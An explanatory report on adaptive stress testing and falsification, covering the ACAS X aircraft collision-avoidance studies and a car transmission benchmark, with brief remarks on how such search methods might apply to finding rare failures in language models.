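# Adaptive stress testing and falsification of autonomous systems as a precedent for language-model oversight

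## Why rare failures call for a search

Adaptive stress testing (AST) and falsification are methods for testing autonomous systems, such as the programs that keep aircraft apart or drive cars. Both use a simulator to search for conditions under which the system fails, rather than running it under ordinary conditions and waiting for a failure. An algorithm varies conditions such as sensor errors and the behaviour of other pilots or drivers, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses the result to choose the conditions for later runs. Falsification looks for any failure, while AST looks for the most likely one.

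Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the first uses of adaptive stress testing. Researchers have since applied it to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). A serious failure in a language model may also be rare, and recognising it may take a person with the right expertise.

### Two aircraft approaching each other

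Two aircraft are on converging paths, and one carries a collision avoidance program. In the last minute before a possible collision, the program estimates where the other aircraft is heading and, if necessary, issues its own pilot an instruction to climb or descend. This program is the *system under test*. Its environment is everything else that affects the outcome, including the other pilot, sensor errors, and the time its own pilot takes to react. A *simulator* is software that runs the program and its environment together in small time steps.

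A *disturbance* is anything in the environment that the tester may vary. One simulated encounter involves a sequence of disturbances, such as how hard the other aircraft accelerates in each second. The *disturbance model* is a probability distribution that gives the likelihood of each disturbance in normal operation. For aircraft, engineers can estimate it from records of real flights. Katz and colleagues describe models built on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of such a model generates the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and another generates their movements from moment to moment. Engineers have to rely on expert judgement where records are lacking, as with new types of aircraft.

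The tester also needs a *requirement*, a statement that every run either satisfies or breaks. The usual one here is that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs, meaning that the two aircraft never pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as a formula:

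always not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100)

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separation in feet. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be collisions. The definition is still useful because it lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point.

When nearly every run satisfies the requirement, knowing only whether a run satisfied or broke it does little to guide the search. So testers usually add a *miss distance*, a measure of how close a run without a failure came to failing. A common choice is the smallest separation between the aircraft during the run. If that separation is 5,000 feet in one run and 600 feet in another, neither is a failure, but the disturbances in the 600-foot run are the ones worth altering further. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), who set out the full method in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, say that a good miss distance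 can greatly speed up the search.

### What waiting costs

Mid-air collisions between airliners are so rare that engineers learn very slowly from experience. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly somewhat more than 75 million hours a year, so this comes to roughly one collision every eight or nine years.

Simulated encounters are much cheaper than real ones, but the obvious way of using them runs into the same difficulty. *Naive Monte Carlo* means drawing disturbances from the disturbance model, running the simulator N times, counting the failures and dividing by N. Let p be the true *failure probability*, the chance that the system fails when disturbances follow their normal distribution. The number of failures will be Np on average, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation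 by the average gives the typical relative error e:

e = √((1 − p) / (Np)), and therefore N = (1 − p) / (p e²) ≈ 1 / (p e²) when p is small.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use this result to explain why self-driving cars need a better testing method. If p is 10⁻⁶ and the tester accepts an error of 10%, so that e is 0.1, then N is 10⁸. Getting the error down to 10% takes about 1/e² = 100 observed failures, however rare they are, and at one failure per million runs, that takes 100 million runs. At one second per run, one processor would need more than three years. Even then, the estimate would be off by more than 10% about one time in three, since e is only one standard deviation.

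Rare failures are even harder to find on real roads, where testing can't run faster than real time. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet's true rate were p deaths per mile, the chance of it covering n miles without a death would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which for the human rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any that existed at the time, would take 12.5 years to drive this distance at an average of 25 miles per hour, day and night.

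And that is the best case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it would take to measure the rate, or to show an improvement on human drivers:

| What the fleet has to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, so a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
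| A rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles, but only a month to drive the 1.6 million. The difference arises because deaths are much rarer than crashes, with human drivers having 190 reported crashes for every 1.09 deaths. Measuring a car's safety therefore gets harder as the car gets safer.

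One fair objection to this calculation is that it treats the car as a complete unknown except for its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues argued that nobody would build such a car without plenty of precautions, so the question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already have. That framing seems right, but it does little to justify waiting for failures to appear. The researcher also conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

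### When the scarce resource is a reader

In the aircraft case, checking a run for failure takes almost no computation, because a few lines of code can compare two distances with two thresholds. Language-model outputs are often harder to check. For example, it may take a pharmacist to tell whether an answer about drug doses is dangerous, and pharmacists' time is harder to increase than computing power.

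If a model fails in one conversation out of 10,000, an expert who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the expert would have to read about 30,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% would take a million transcripts.

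One option is to have a *judge*, a model or classifier that decides whether an output counts as a failure, read the transcripts, though somebody then has to check the judge. Another is to change which transcripts the expert reads. If a search could raise the share of failures from one in 10,000 to one in ten, 1,000 transcripts would contain about 100 failures. The expert would then have failures to study, but could no longer estimate the failure rate directly from the transcripts, because they would not be a random sample.

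### Three tasks with three answers

Corso and colleagues divide the field into three tasks. *Falsification* means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system break the requirement. *Most likely failure* analysis means finding the failing sequence with the highest probability under the disturbance model. *Failure probability* estimation means estimating the total probability of all failing sequences.

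These can sound like three degrees of effort on one problem, but they can have quite different answers. Here is an invented example. Suppose that exactly 1,002 sequences of disturbances lead to an NMAC, and that they fall into these groups:

| What happens | Failing sequences | Probability of each | Probability of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft dives straight at ours | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
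| Our pilot reacts very late | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Small altitude errors mislead the program | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Finding any one of the 1,002 sequences is enough for falsification. A search guided only by miss distance might well return the dive, because flying one aircraft at the other is the most direct way to bring them together. The most likely failure is the late reaction, which is 200 times as probable as any single altitude-error sequence and 400 times as probable as the dive. But the altitude errors, though individually unlikely, together account for five sixths of the total failure probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so repairing the late reaction alone would remove only a sixth of the risk.

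The dive also shows why finding a failure can be of little use on its own. Lee and colleagues point out that in many settings a failure is almost always reachable. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into our lane too late for any driving program to avoid the crash, so the crash teaches engineers little about the program. AST therefore rewards the search for choosing likely disturbances as well as for reaching a failure.

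Using likelihood, however, requires a disturbance model, which falsification can do without. Errors in that model affect the failure probability most, and O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimates are meaningful only insofar as ordinary traffic behaviour can be modelled. Suppose that, in the example, late reactions are really ten times as common as the model assumes. The late reaction is still the most likely failure, but the failure probability rises from 2.4 to 6 in a million. Finding the most likely failure requires only that the model rank the failures correctly, which is a weaker but still real requirement.

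### Proofs, and searches that find nothing

All three tasks can miss failures. *Formal verification* can rule them out. It involves describing the system and its environment mathematically, then either checking every possible behaviour or proving a theorem that covers them all. If the check or proof succeeds, the system as described has no failures of the kind in question. Katz and colleagues give the example of a neural network that compresses the large table of numbers behind ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance program that airliners carry today. A verification tool can check that the network always advises an aircraft to climb when the other aircraft is below it and both are in level flight.

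Ten possible disturbances at each of 40 time steps give 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, too many to check one by one. Some methods avoid checking each sequence, but according to Lee and colleagues, they are still usually applied to simplified models or to only parts of the system. A proof then holds only for the simplified model or the parts covered. Corso and colleagues note that tools can verify properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large.

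Verification also needs an exact statement of what to prove. O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that one exists for driving, and ask whether a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it has behaved correctly. Defining "a harmful answer" for a language model seems no easier.

*Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), the current standard textbook on the subject, covers search, probability estimation and formal methods within one framework.

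Sampling and search are not guaranteed to be complete, but they can work with a *black box*, a system whose insides the tester cannot see or cannot make sense of. They are also good at proving that failures exist, because one failing run is enough to show that the system breaks the requirement in the simulator. Anyone who has the disturbances can replay that run.

A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, and in one respect it is less informative than random sampling. Three million random runs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below one in a million. This is Kalra and Paddock's calculation again, with runs in place of miles. (Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is so loose for rare events that the same claim would require nearly two trillion runs.) Three million runs of a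 search don't support that claim, because the algorithm chose them instead of sampling at random. It may have used most of them to refine one unpromising manoeuvre while the failures lay elsewhere. Importance sampling can recover a probability by drawing runs from a distribution in which failures are common and then correcting for the difference, but the estimate can still be wrong if that distribution leaves out some of the failures.

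Testers can also measure how evenly their runs cover the space of possible disturbances. Even coverage is some evidence of thoroughness, but the runs can still miss a small region where the system fails. In a plain-language companion to the survey, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

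## Adaptive stress testing of an aircraft collision avoidance system

American airliners have had to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since 1993. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, TCAS queries nearby aircraft by radio once a second, uses the replies to work out their height and distance, and applies fixed rules to decide whether its own pilot should climb or descend. ACAS X, the successor commissioned by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), instead uses stored tables to score each possible instruction, then issues the one with the best score. ACAS X should prevent more collisions than TCAS and give fewer unnecessary alerts.

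Lee and colleagues belonged to the team that checked ACAS X during its development. They used AST on a series of prototypes and reported the failures they found to the developers.

### What the search could vary

Pilots call an instruction from one of these systems a *resolution advisory*. It usually comes 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. A typical advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the danger persists, the system can increase the rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

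Lee and colleagues simulated up to 50 seconds of flight in one-second steps. All the aircraft in an encounter carried the same collision avoidance program, and their sensors had no noise. Pilots obeyed every advisory, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three. The disturbances were how the pilots turned, climbed and changed speed when they weren't following an advisory. For two-aircraft encounters, the likelihood of each manoeuvre came from a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data.

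With this set-up, the search can find an awkward sequence of turns and climbs, but not a sensor error or a pilot who ignores an advisory. According to FAA figures in The Air Current, only 65% of pilots comply with TCAS advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend.

### Scoring a run

In symbols, the aim of AST is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, provided that the run ends in a failure.

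Here x₀ stands for the disturbances in the first step, s₀ for the state of the simulation at that moment, and p for their likelihood under the disturbance model. Lee and colleagues hand this problem to *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that learn by trial and error which choices lead to high scores. The score for a run has three parts:

- For every step before the end, the run earns log p(x | s), the logarithm of the likelihood of that step's disturbances.
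- If the run ends in an NMAC, it earns a fixed bonus, R.
- If the run ends without an NMAC, it loses d, the miss distance.

The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while the likelihood of a sequence is the product of its steps' likelihoods. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the failing run with the highest score is also the most likely one.

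This invented encounter is small enough to score by hand. The other aircraft is 350 feet above ours, and the two will pass after three steps. In each step, the other pilot stays level (probability 0.79), descends 100 feet (0.20) or dives 200 feet (0.01). If the gap is below 200 feet after any step, the program on our aircraft issues an advisory to descend. Our pilot takes one step to react, then opens the gap by 200 feet per step. A gap of less than 100 feet when the aircraft pass is an NMAC. The bonus is 100, and the miss distance is the final gap in feet.

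| What the other pilot does | Gap at passing | Sum of log-likelihoods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, level, level | 350 feet | −0.7 | −350.7 |
| Dive, descend, level | 250 feet | −6.5 | −256.5 |
| Level, descend, dive | 50 feet (NMAC) | −6.5 | 93.5 |
| Descend, descend, descend | 50 feet (NMAC) | −4.8 | 95.2 |

The middle two runs contain the same manoeuvres and are equally likely, but only the early dive triggers the advisory in time for our pilot to act on it. The run with three gentle descents scores highest because it is about five times as likely as the run with the late dive. It is also the most likely of the 11 failing sequences in this encounter.

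The bonus has to be large because likelihood alone favors flights without failures. The other pilot is most likely to stay level. If the miss distance were in nautical miles and the bonus were zero, staying level throughout would score about −0.8, which beats the −4.8 of the best failure, and the search would return a flight with no failure. To prevent this, the difference between the bonus for failing and the penalty for missing must exceed anything the search could gain by picking likelier disturbances. That gain can be large in a realistic encounter. One of the NMACs that Lee and colleagues found has a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is about −40.

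In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give a failure a reward of zero and a run without one a heavy penalty, which they set to infinity for the aircraft case. Even a very improbable failure therefore scores higher than any safe run.

The miss distance, here the smallest straight-line separation between the aircraft, is a slightly imperfect guide to whether an NMAC occurs. Two aircraft 450 feet apart at the same height meet the definition, but two aircraft with one 150 feet directly above the other do not. Once a run ends in an NMAC, its severity doesn't affect the score. A pass at 450 feet counts the same as a collision, so from then on the search tries only to find a more likely failure.

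### Searching with random seeds

A good search goes back to a promising point in a run and tries a different continuation. This was difficult with ACAS X because the FAA supplied it as a compiled file. Lee and colleagues could run the program one step at a time, but they couldn't inspect its memory or restore it to an earlier state.

They solved this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The search chooses one seed for each second of flight, and the simulator uses it to draw the pilots' manoeuvres for that second. A list of seeds therefore fixes the whole run. To return to the 20th second, the search restarts the simulator and replays the first 20 seeds, which brings the sealed program back to the same state.

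The method for choosing seeds is a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a branching record of the choices tried so far and how well they turned out. Each run goes as follows:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter, which is the root of the tree. Let N be the number of earlier visits to the current point. If the search has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there, draw a new one at random.
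2. Otherwise, choose the existing seed with the highest value of Q + 100 × √(ln N / n). Here Q is the average score of the runs that continued with that seed, and n is how many there have been.
3. Advance the simulator by one second and repeat, until the run reaches a point that isn't in the tree. Add that point.
4. From there, draw seeds at random until the run ends.
5. Use the score to update Q for every seed chosen within the tree. If the run has the highest score so far, save its complete list of seeds.

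The limit on new seeds is necessary because there are so many possible seeds. If the search drew a new one at every visit, it would never retry any of them and so could not determine which were good. With these settings, a search of 2,000 runs tries about 320 different seeds for the first second, each about six times on average.

The square root in the second step keeps the search from settling too early. At a point with 100 visits, a seed tried 25 times gets about 43 points added to its average, while one tried only four times gets about 107. The search will therefore try the second seed again unless its average is at least 64 points lower than the first's.

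Suppose one run in the invented encounter goes level, level, descend. The aircraft pass 250 feet apart, and the run scores about −252. In another run, which goes descend, level, descend, they pass 150 feet apart, and the score is about −153. Descending in the first second now looks about 100 points better than staying level, so the search spends more of its runs on sequences that start with a descent and eventually tries three descents in a row.

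The search can't make small adjustments to a manoeuvre by changing its seed, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated manoeuvres. If a left turn at the tenth second nearly causes a collision, the search can't deliberately try a slightly tighter turn. It can only keep the first nine seconds and draw a new seed. But seeds drawn at random produce manoeuvres in the proportions set by the disturbance model, so the search leans towards ordinary flying even before the score rewards it.

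### The failures it found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of the 100. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each, and found an NMAC in 25 of the 100.

These percentages are not failure probabilities. Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions for the two-aircraft encounters from a distribution of realistic configurations that were likely to lead to an NMAC. In the three-aircraft encounters, they placed the aircraft on a circle, all heading for the centre, so that without intervention they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search also had a thousand or more attempts at each encounter.

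They also compared the tree search with naive Monte Carlo on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more NMACs as its time increased, while naive Monte Carlo found none at any time limit. This is good evidence that guided search is better than random sampling at finding failures. It is weaker evidence for the merits of this particular search, since the comparison included no other guided method.

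Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on the pilot's five-second delay in responding to an advisory. In one, the program on the first aircraft issued an advisory to climb. Before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first then climbed towards the second from below. The program reversed the advisory, but the pilot took three more seconds to react, and the near mid-air collision (NMAC) came 36 seconds into the encounter. The advisory, the delay and the crossing each look harmless alone, and a tester writing scenarios by hand might not think to combine them. Lee and colleagues observed that few of the NMACs had a single cause.

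Other failures were less informative. In some, an aircraft that had been flying level suddenly accelerated towards the other just as they were about to pass, leaving no time for any advisory to work. In others, the pilot manoeuvred hard against the advisory during the delay before obeying it. Designers could make ACAS X alert earlier to allow for sudden manoeuvres, but it would then also alert in many encounters that posed no danger.

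The most interesting three-aircraft failure came from a flaw in how the programs coordinate. When two aircraft are in conflict, their programs exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. With three aircraft, this happens separately for each pair, and one aircraft may receive contradictory messages from the other two. That aircraft normally holds level while the others go around it. In the failure, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and so got the same vertical instruction. They kept converging without gaining any vertical separation.

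The ACAS X and TCAS teams already knew about this problem and were working on it. But the search found it without any hint from the testers, and experts considered it a real and important flaw. That is some reason to trust the search when nobody knows in advance what the flaws are.

### Comparing two programs

To avoid NMACs that no program could have prevented, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, searched for encounters in which one program fails and another succeeds. They ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and fed the same seeds to both. The score was

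(R if ACAS X fails, otherwise −d₁) − (R if TCAS fails, otherwise −d₂) + the log-likelihoods of both runs,

where d₁ and d₂ are the two miss distances. The search does best when the aircraft with ACAS X have an NMAC and the aircraft with TCAS stay far apart. The tree search itself needed no changes, because it only ever deals with seeds and scores.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. While the two programs give the same advice, the same seeds produce the same manoeuvres in both simulators. Once the advice differs, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed may produce different manoeuvres. In principle, part of the difference in outcome could come from the pilots.

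Lee and colleagues also added a penalty for pilots who accelerate heavily against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about such failures and wanted to see others. Once experts understand one kind of failure, changing the score can stop the search from returning more of it, which makes better use of their time.

The researchers searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. They then swapped the programs and searched for encounters in which only TCAS fails.

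| | Runs with an NMAC, out of 27,000 | Starting positions they came from, out of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Only ACAS X fails | 28 | 10 |
| Only TCAS fails | 39 | 22 |

Each search took three hours on a single processor, twice as long as an ordinary AST search. The 2,700 searches for ACAS X failures therefore took 8,100 processor-hours, or about 11 months on one processor. Of these searches, 2,690 found no failure.

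Lee and colleagues found the 39% increase, from 28 to 39, reassuring because it agreed with earlier studies in which ACAS X was the safer system. Starting positions are a better basis for comparison, since runs from the same position can be nearly identical. If the two programs were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would still occur about one time in 20.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory obtained much stronger evidence by running both programs on large sets of simulated encounters. In a set of six million, an NMAC occurred in about one encounter in 4,600 with TCAS and one in 5,700 with ACAS X. A set of 75 million showed a similar improvement of 17%. Simulation on that scale can measure how much safer one program is than another, but it doesn't single out the rare encounters in which the safer program does worse.

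The differential search showed that the late alerts of ACAS X, which spare pilots many false alarms, can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. It also found an encounter that ACAS X handled better than TCAS. TCAS issued advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude and then reversed them, so the aircraft crossed twice more and ended in an NMAC. Lee and colleagues suspect that ACAS X did better because it estimates more accurately how fast the other aircraft is climbing. The same technique could compare a new version of a program with the previous one to check for new failures.

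### How likely the failures are

AST is supposed to find likely failures, so it is worth looking at the likelihoods that Lee and colleagues reported, along with their own comments:

| NMAC | Reported likelihood | Comment by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft turns fast while the other descends fast | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | "operationally very unlikely" |
| Both aircraft turn towards each other (only ACAS X fails) | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | very rare, and perhaps an unreachable starting position |
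| Three aircraft receive contradictory messages | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | very rare but important |
| One aircraft turns while climbing over 80 feet per second (only ACAS X fails) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | "operationally very rare" |

The highest figure is about four trillion times the lowest, yet the comments are almost the same. One reason is that the figures are *probability densities*. When a disturbance can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact value has a probability of zero, and the density measures only how concentrated the probability is around that value. Densities also depend on the units. In a 40-second run with one climb rate per second, switching from feet per second to feet per minute would divide the density by 60⁴⁰, or about 10⁷¹, without changing the flight. Runs of the same length would keep their order, but runs end at different times (the NMACs above range from 38 to 48 seconds),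 so the choice of units could determine which of two failures counts as more likely.

The likelihood also leaves out the starting position, which stays fixed during each search. In the encounter where both aircraft turn towards each other, Lee and colleagues doubted whether aircraft would ever get into that position. So a failure can be the most likely one from its starting position and still be very unlikely overall.

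The model also gets some probabilities wrong. A real pilot gets a warning about nearby traffic well before the first resolution advisory, and so is less likely to swerve towards it. The simulator didn't include the effect of these warnings, so sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than the model implies. The model also underestimates how often pilots disregard advisories, because it assigns that behaviour zero probability.

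Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure is useful partly because its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure. This is correct, but only if AST finds the true maximum. They acknowledge that AST can get stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbours, in which case a more likely failure may exist and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

"Likely" is therefore only relative here. Lee and colleagues didn't run the same search without the likelihood term, so it is unclear how much the term improves the failures the search finds.

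### Sorting the failures for experts

An effective search produces more failures than people can easily review by hand. Lee and colleagues sorted the NMACs from their first searches manually, looking at plots of each encounter and grouping those that seemed to share a cause. This is feasible for 18 encounters, but a later round of stress testing produced 863 NMACs among 10,000 encounters. Each encounter had 77 variables recorded every second for 50 seconds, or 3,850 values.

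In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) automated the sorting with a decision tree. An ordinary decision tree splits the data with simple questions, such as whether the climb rate at second 34 was above some threshold. That works badly for flights because the same manoeuvre may come at second 31 in one encounter and second 37 in another. Their tree can use rules about time, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the vertical rate is below 2".

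An algorithm that imitates evolution looks for a good rule at each branch, combining and altering candidates and keeping those with the lowest value of

w₁ × I + w₂ × N.

I measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. A group containing only NMACs or only other encounters contributes zero, and an even mixture contributes 0.5. N is the size of the rule, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much accuracy the tree gives up for shorter rules. The algorithm then splits each group again, up to four times in all. The rules along the path to a group describe it, and simply replacing their symbols with phrases turns them into English.

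On encounters it hadn't seen before, the tree distinguished NMACs from other encounters with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary decision tree. Both figures make the methods look better than they are, because answering "no NMAC" every time would be right 91.4% of the time. Averaging the accuracy on NMACs and the accuracy on other encounters corrects for this, and gives 90.5% for the tree and 80.8% for the ordinary decision tree.

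One such tree produced 16 groups, six of them made up of NMACs. An expert could start with six descriptions and a few examples of each instead of 863 plots. Three of the groups show the range:

- In one, which had only two encounters, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other seconds before they met. Lee and colleagues thought it unlikely that any reasonable system could prevent this.
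- In another, the aircraft crossed in altitude early on and seemed to be separating, so ACAS X held back its advisory to avoid a needless alert. They then turned back towards each other.
- In a third, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's delay. This was the pattern that the hand-sorting had found in an older prototype.

The tree doesn't guarantee that each group has one cause. It is trained to separate NMACs from other encounters, so two different kinds of NMAC can end up together if the same rule picks out both. Lee and colleagues also judged how readable the rules were by counting their terms, about five per rule. They didn't test whether engineers understood the failures better or faster. The tree also doesn't show which groups matter. Someone who knew how pilots fly had to dismiss the sudden manoeuvres as too rare to worry about.

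### ACAS X in 2026

In September 2018 RTCA, a standards body for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to the case for certifying it. The FAA approved a technical standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2020, and two years later stopped taking applications to certify new TCAS systems. But The Air Current reported that, as of March 2026, the FAA had not yet certified a commercial version. The simulated failures therefore can't be checked against a record of airline service.

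Interest in the system grew after 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, D.C. It was the first mid-air collision involving a US airliner since the TCAS requirement took effect. The aircraft were about 300 feet above the ground, and neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa issues resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. The stress tests could not have produced this accident because every aircraft in them carried a collision avoidance system, and the helicopter had none.

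The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the collision, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on all aircraft now required to carry TCAS. A House bill would require ACAS Xa on those aircraft, according to a summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). On 7 December 2026, negotiators from both chambers announced a final agreement on an aviation safety bill. The main equipment requirement described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* is ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots nearby aircraft and that ACAS X needs to work.

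## Falsifying a car's transmission model against written requirements

The separation between two aircraft is an obvious miss distance, but many requirements have no obvious equivalent. A carmaker might require that a gearbox never shift into first gear and out again within 2.5 seconds, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a run to come close to breaking that. Engineers using falsification tools therefore write each requirement in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. A program can then work out a miss distance from the formula.

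The usual test case is a model of a car with an automatic transmission. *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) adapted it from a demonstration in Simulink, a widely used program for simulating machines. The disturbances are the throttle and the brake, and the outputs are the car's speed, engine speed and gear. The car always starts at rest, and the same inputs always give the same outputs. There is no disturbance model, because falsification doesn't need one.

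### Two requirements

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, includes ten requirements for this model. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list them all. Two of the simplest are:

- **AT1:** for the first 20 seconds, the car's speed v always stays below 120 miles per hour. In symbols, □[0,20] (v < 120).
- **AT2:** for the first 10 seconds, the engine speed ω always stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm). In symbols, □[0,10] (ω < 4750).

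The box means "always", and the brackets give the time interval in seconds. Longer requirements combine these pieces with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

A car can break AT1 just by going fast, without being defective. Hoxha and colleagues suggest several thresholds for each speed, because changing them makes a requirement easier or harder to break. So the benchmark is useful for comparing search methods, but the failures themselves are of little interest.

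### Robustness

The *robustness* of a run is the signed margin by which it meets or breaks a requirement. It is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run breaks it. A few rules are enough to calculate it:

- For a comparison such as v < 120, it is the difference, 120 − v.
- For "always", it is the smallest value over the period.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "A or B", the larger.
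- "Not A" reverses the sign, and "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B".

Here are some invented readings from one run:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed v (mph) | 0 | 48 | 82 | 101 | 112 |
| 120 − v | 120 | 72 | 38 | 19 | 8 |
| Engine speed ω (rpm) | 0 | 4,450 | 3,900 | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| 4750 − ω | 4,750 | 300 | 850 | outside the period | outside the period |

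The robustness of AT1 is the smallest number in the third row, 8. For AT2 it is 300. For "AT1 and AT2" it is the smaller of these, which is 8. If the car had reached 123 mph at the end, the robustness of both AT1 and the combined requirement would have been −3. (Real tools take many more readings. The competition's model produces one every hundredth of a second.)

### Getting below zero

A search finds a failure when it finds inputs that make the robustness negative. It can't try every way of pressing two pedals, so the tester describes each pedal by its position at a few moments. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves, so the search only has to choose ten numbers.

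Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, in *S-TaLiRo*, describe a toolbox that looks for the run with the lowest robustness. Breach is another long-established tool that works in the same way. Both offer a choice of optimisers, including *simulated annealing*:

1. Choose the ten numbers at random, run the simulator and calculate the robustness.
2. Change the numbers slightly and run it again.
3. If the robustness fell, keep the change. If it rose by an amount Δ, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature.
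4. Lower T a little and go back to step 2. Stop when the robustness is negative or the budget runs out.

At a temperature of 10, the search keeps a change that raises the robustness by 5 about 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% at a temperature of 1. Early on, when the temperature is high, the search can therefore escape from inputs that are better than their neighbours but not good enough. Later it mostly moves to inputs with lower robustness. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, had more success with another of Breach's optimisers, CMA-ES, which improves a group of inputs at once.

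Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give two inputs, both without braking, that could be the last steps of a search on AT1. In the first, the throttle is fully open at the first three points (0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds) and closed from the fourth. The car reaches 119.6 mph within the 20 seconds, and the robustness is +0.42. A parked car's robustness would be 120, so this run is a far better one to improve. In the second, the throttle stays fully open, the car reaches 120.2 mph, and the robustness is −0.21.

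### When one signal hides another

Requirement AT6b is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 50 mph for the first 8. To break it, the car has to pick up speed early without the engine ever turning fast. By the rules above, its robustness is the larger of

(highest engine speed − 3000) and (50 − highest car speed in the first 8 seconds).

Suppose the engine peaks at 4,500 rpm and the car at 45 mph. The two terms are 1,500 and 5, so the robustness is 1,500. It would still be 1,500 if the car had peaked at 20 mph or 49 mph. The search gets no information about the car's speed until the engine's peak is within a few rpm of the limit. The easiest way to get there is to ease off the throttle, which also slows the car.

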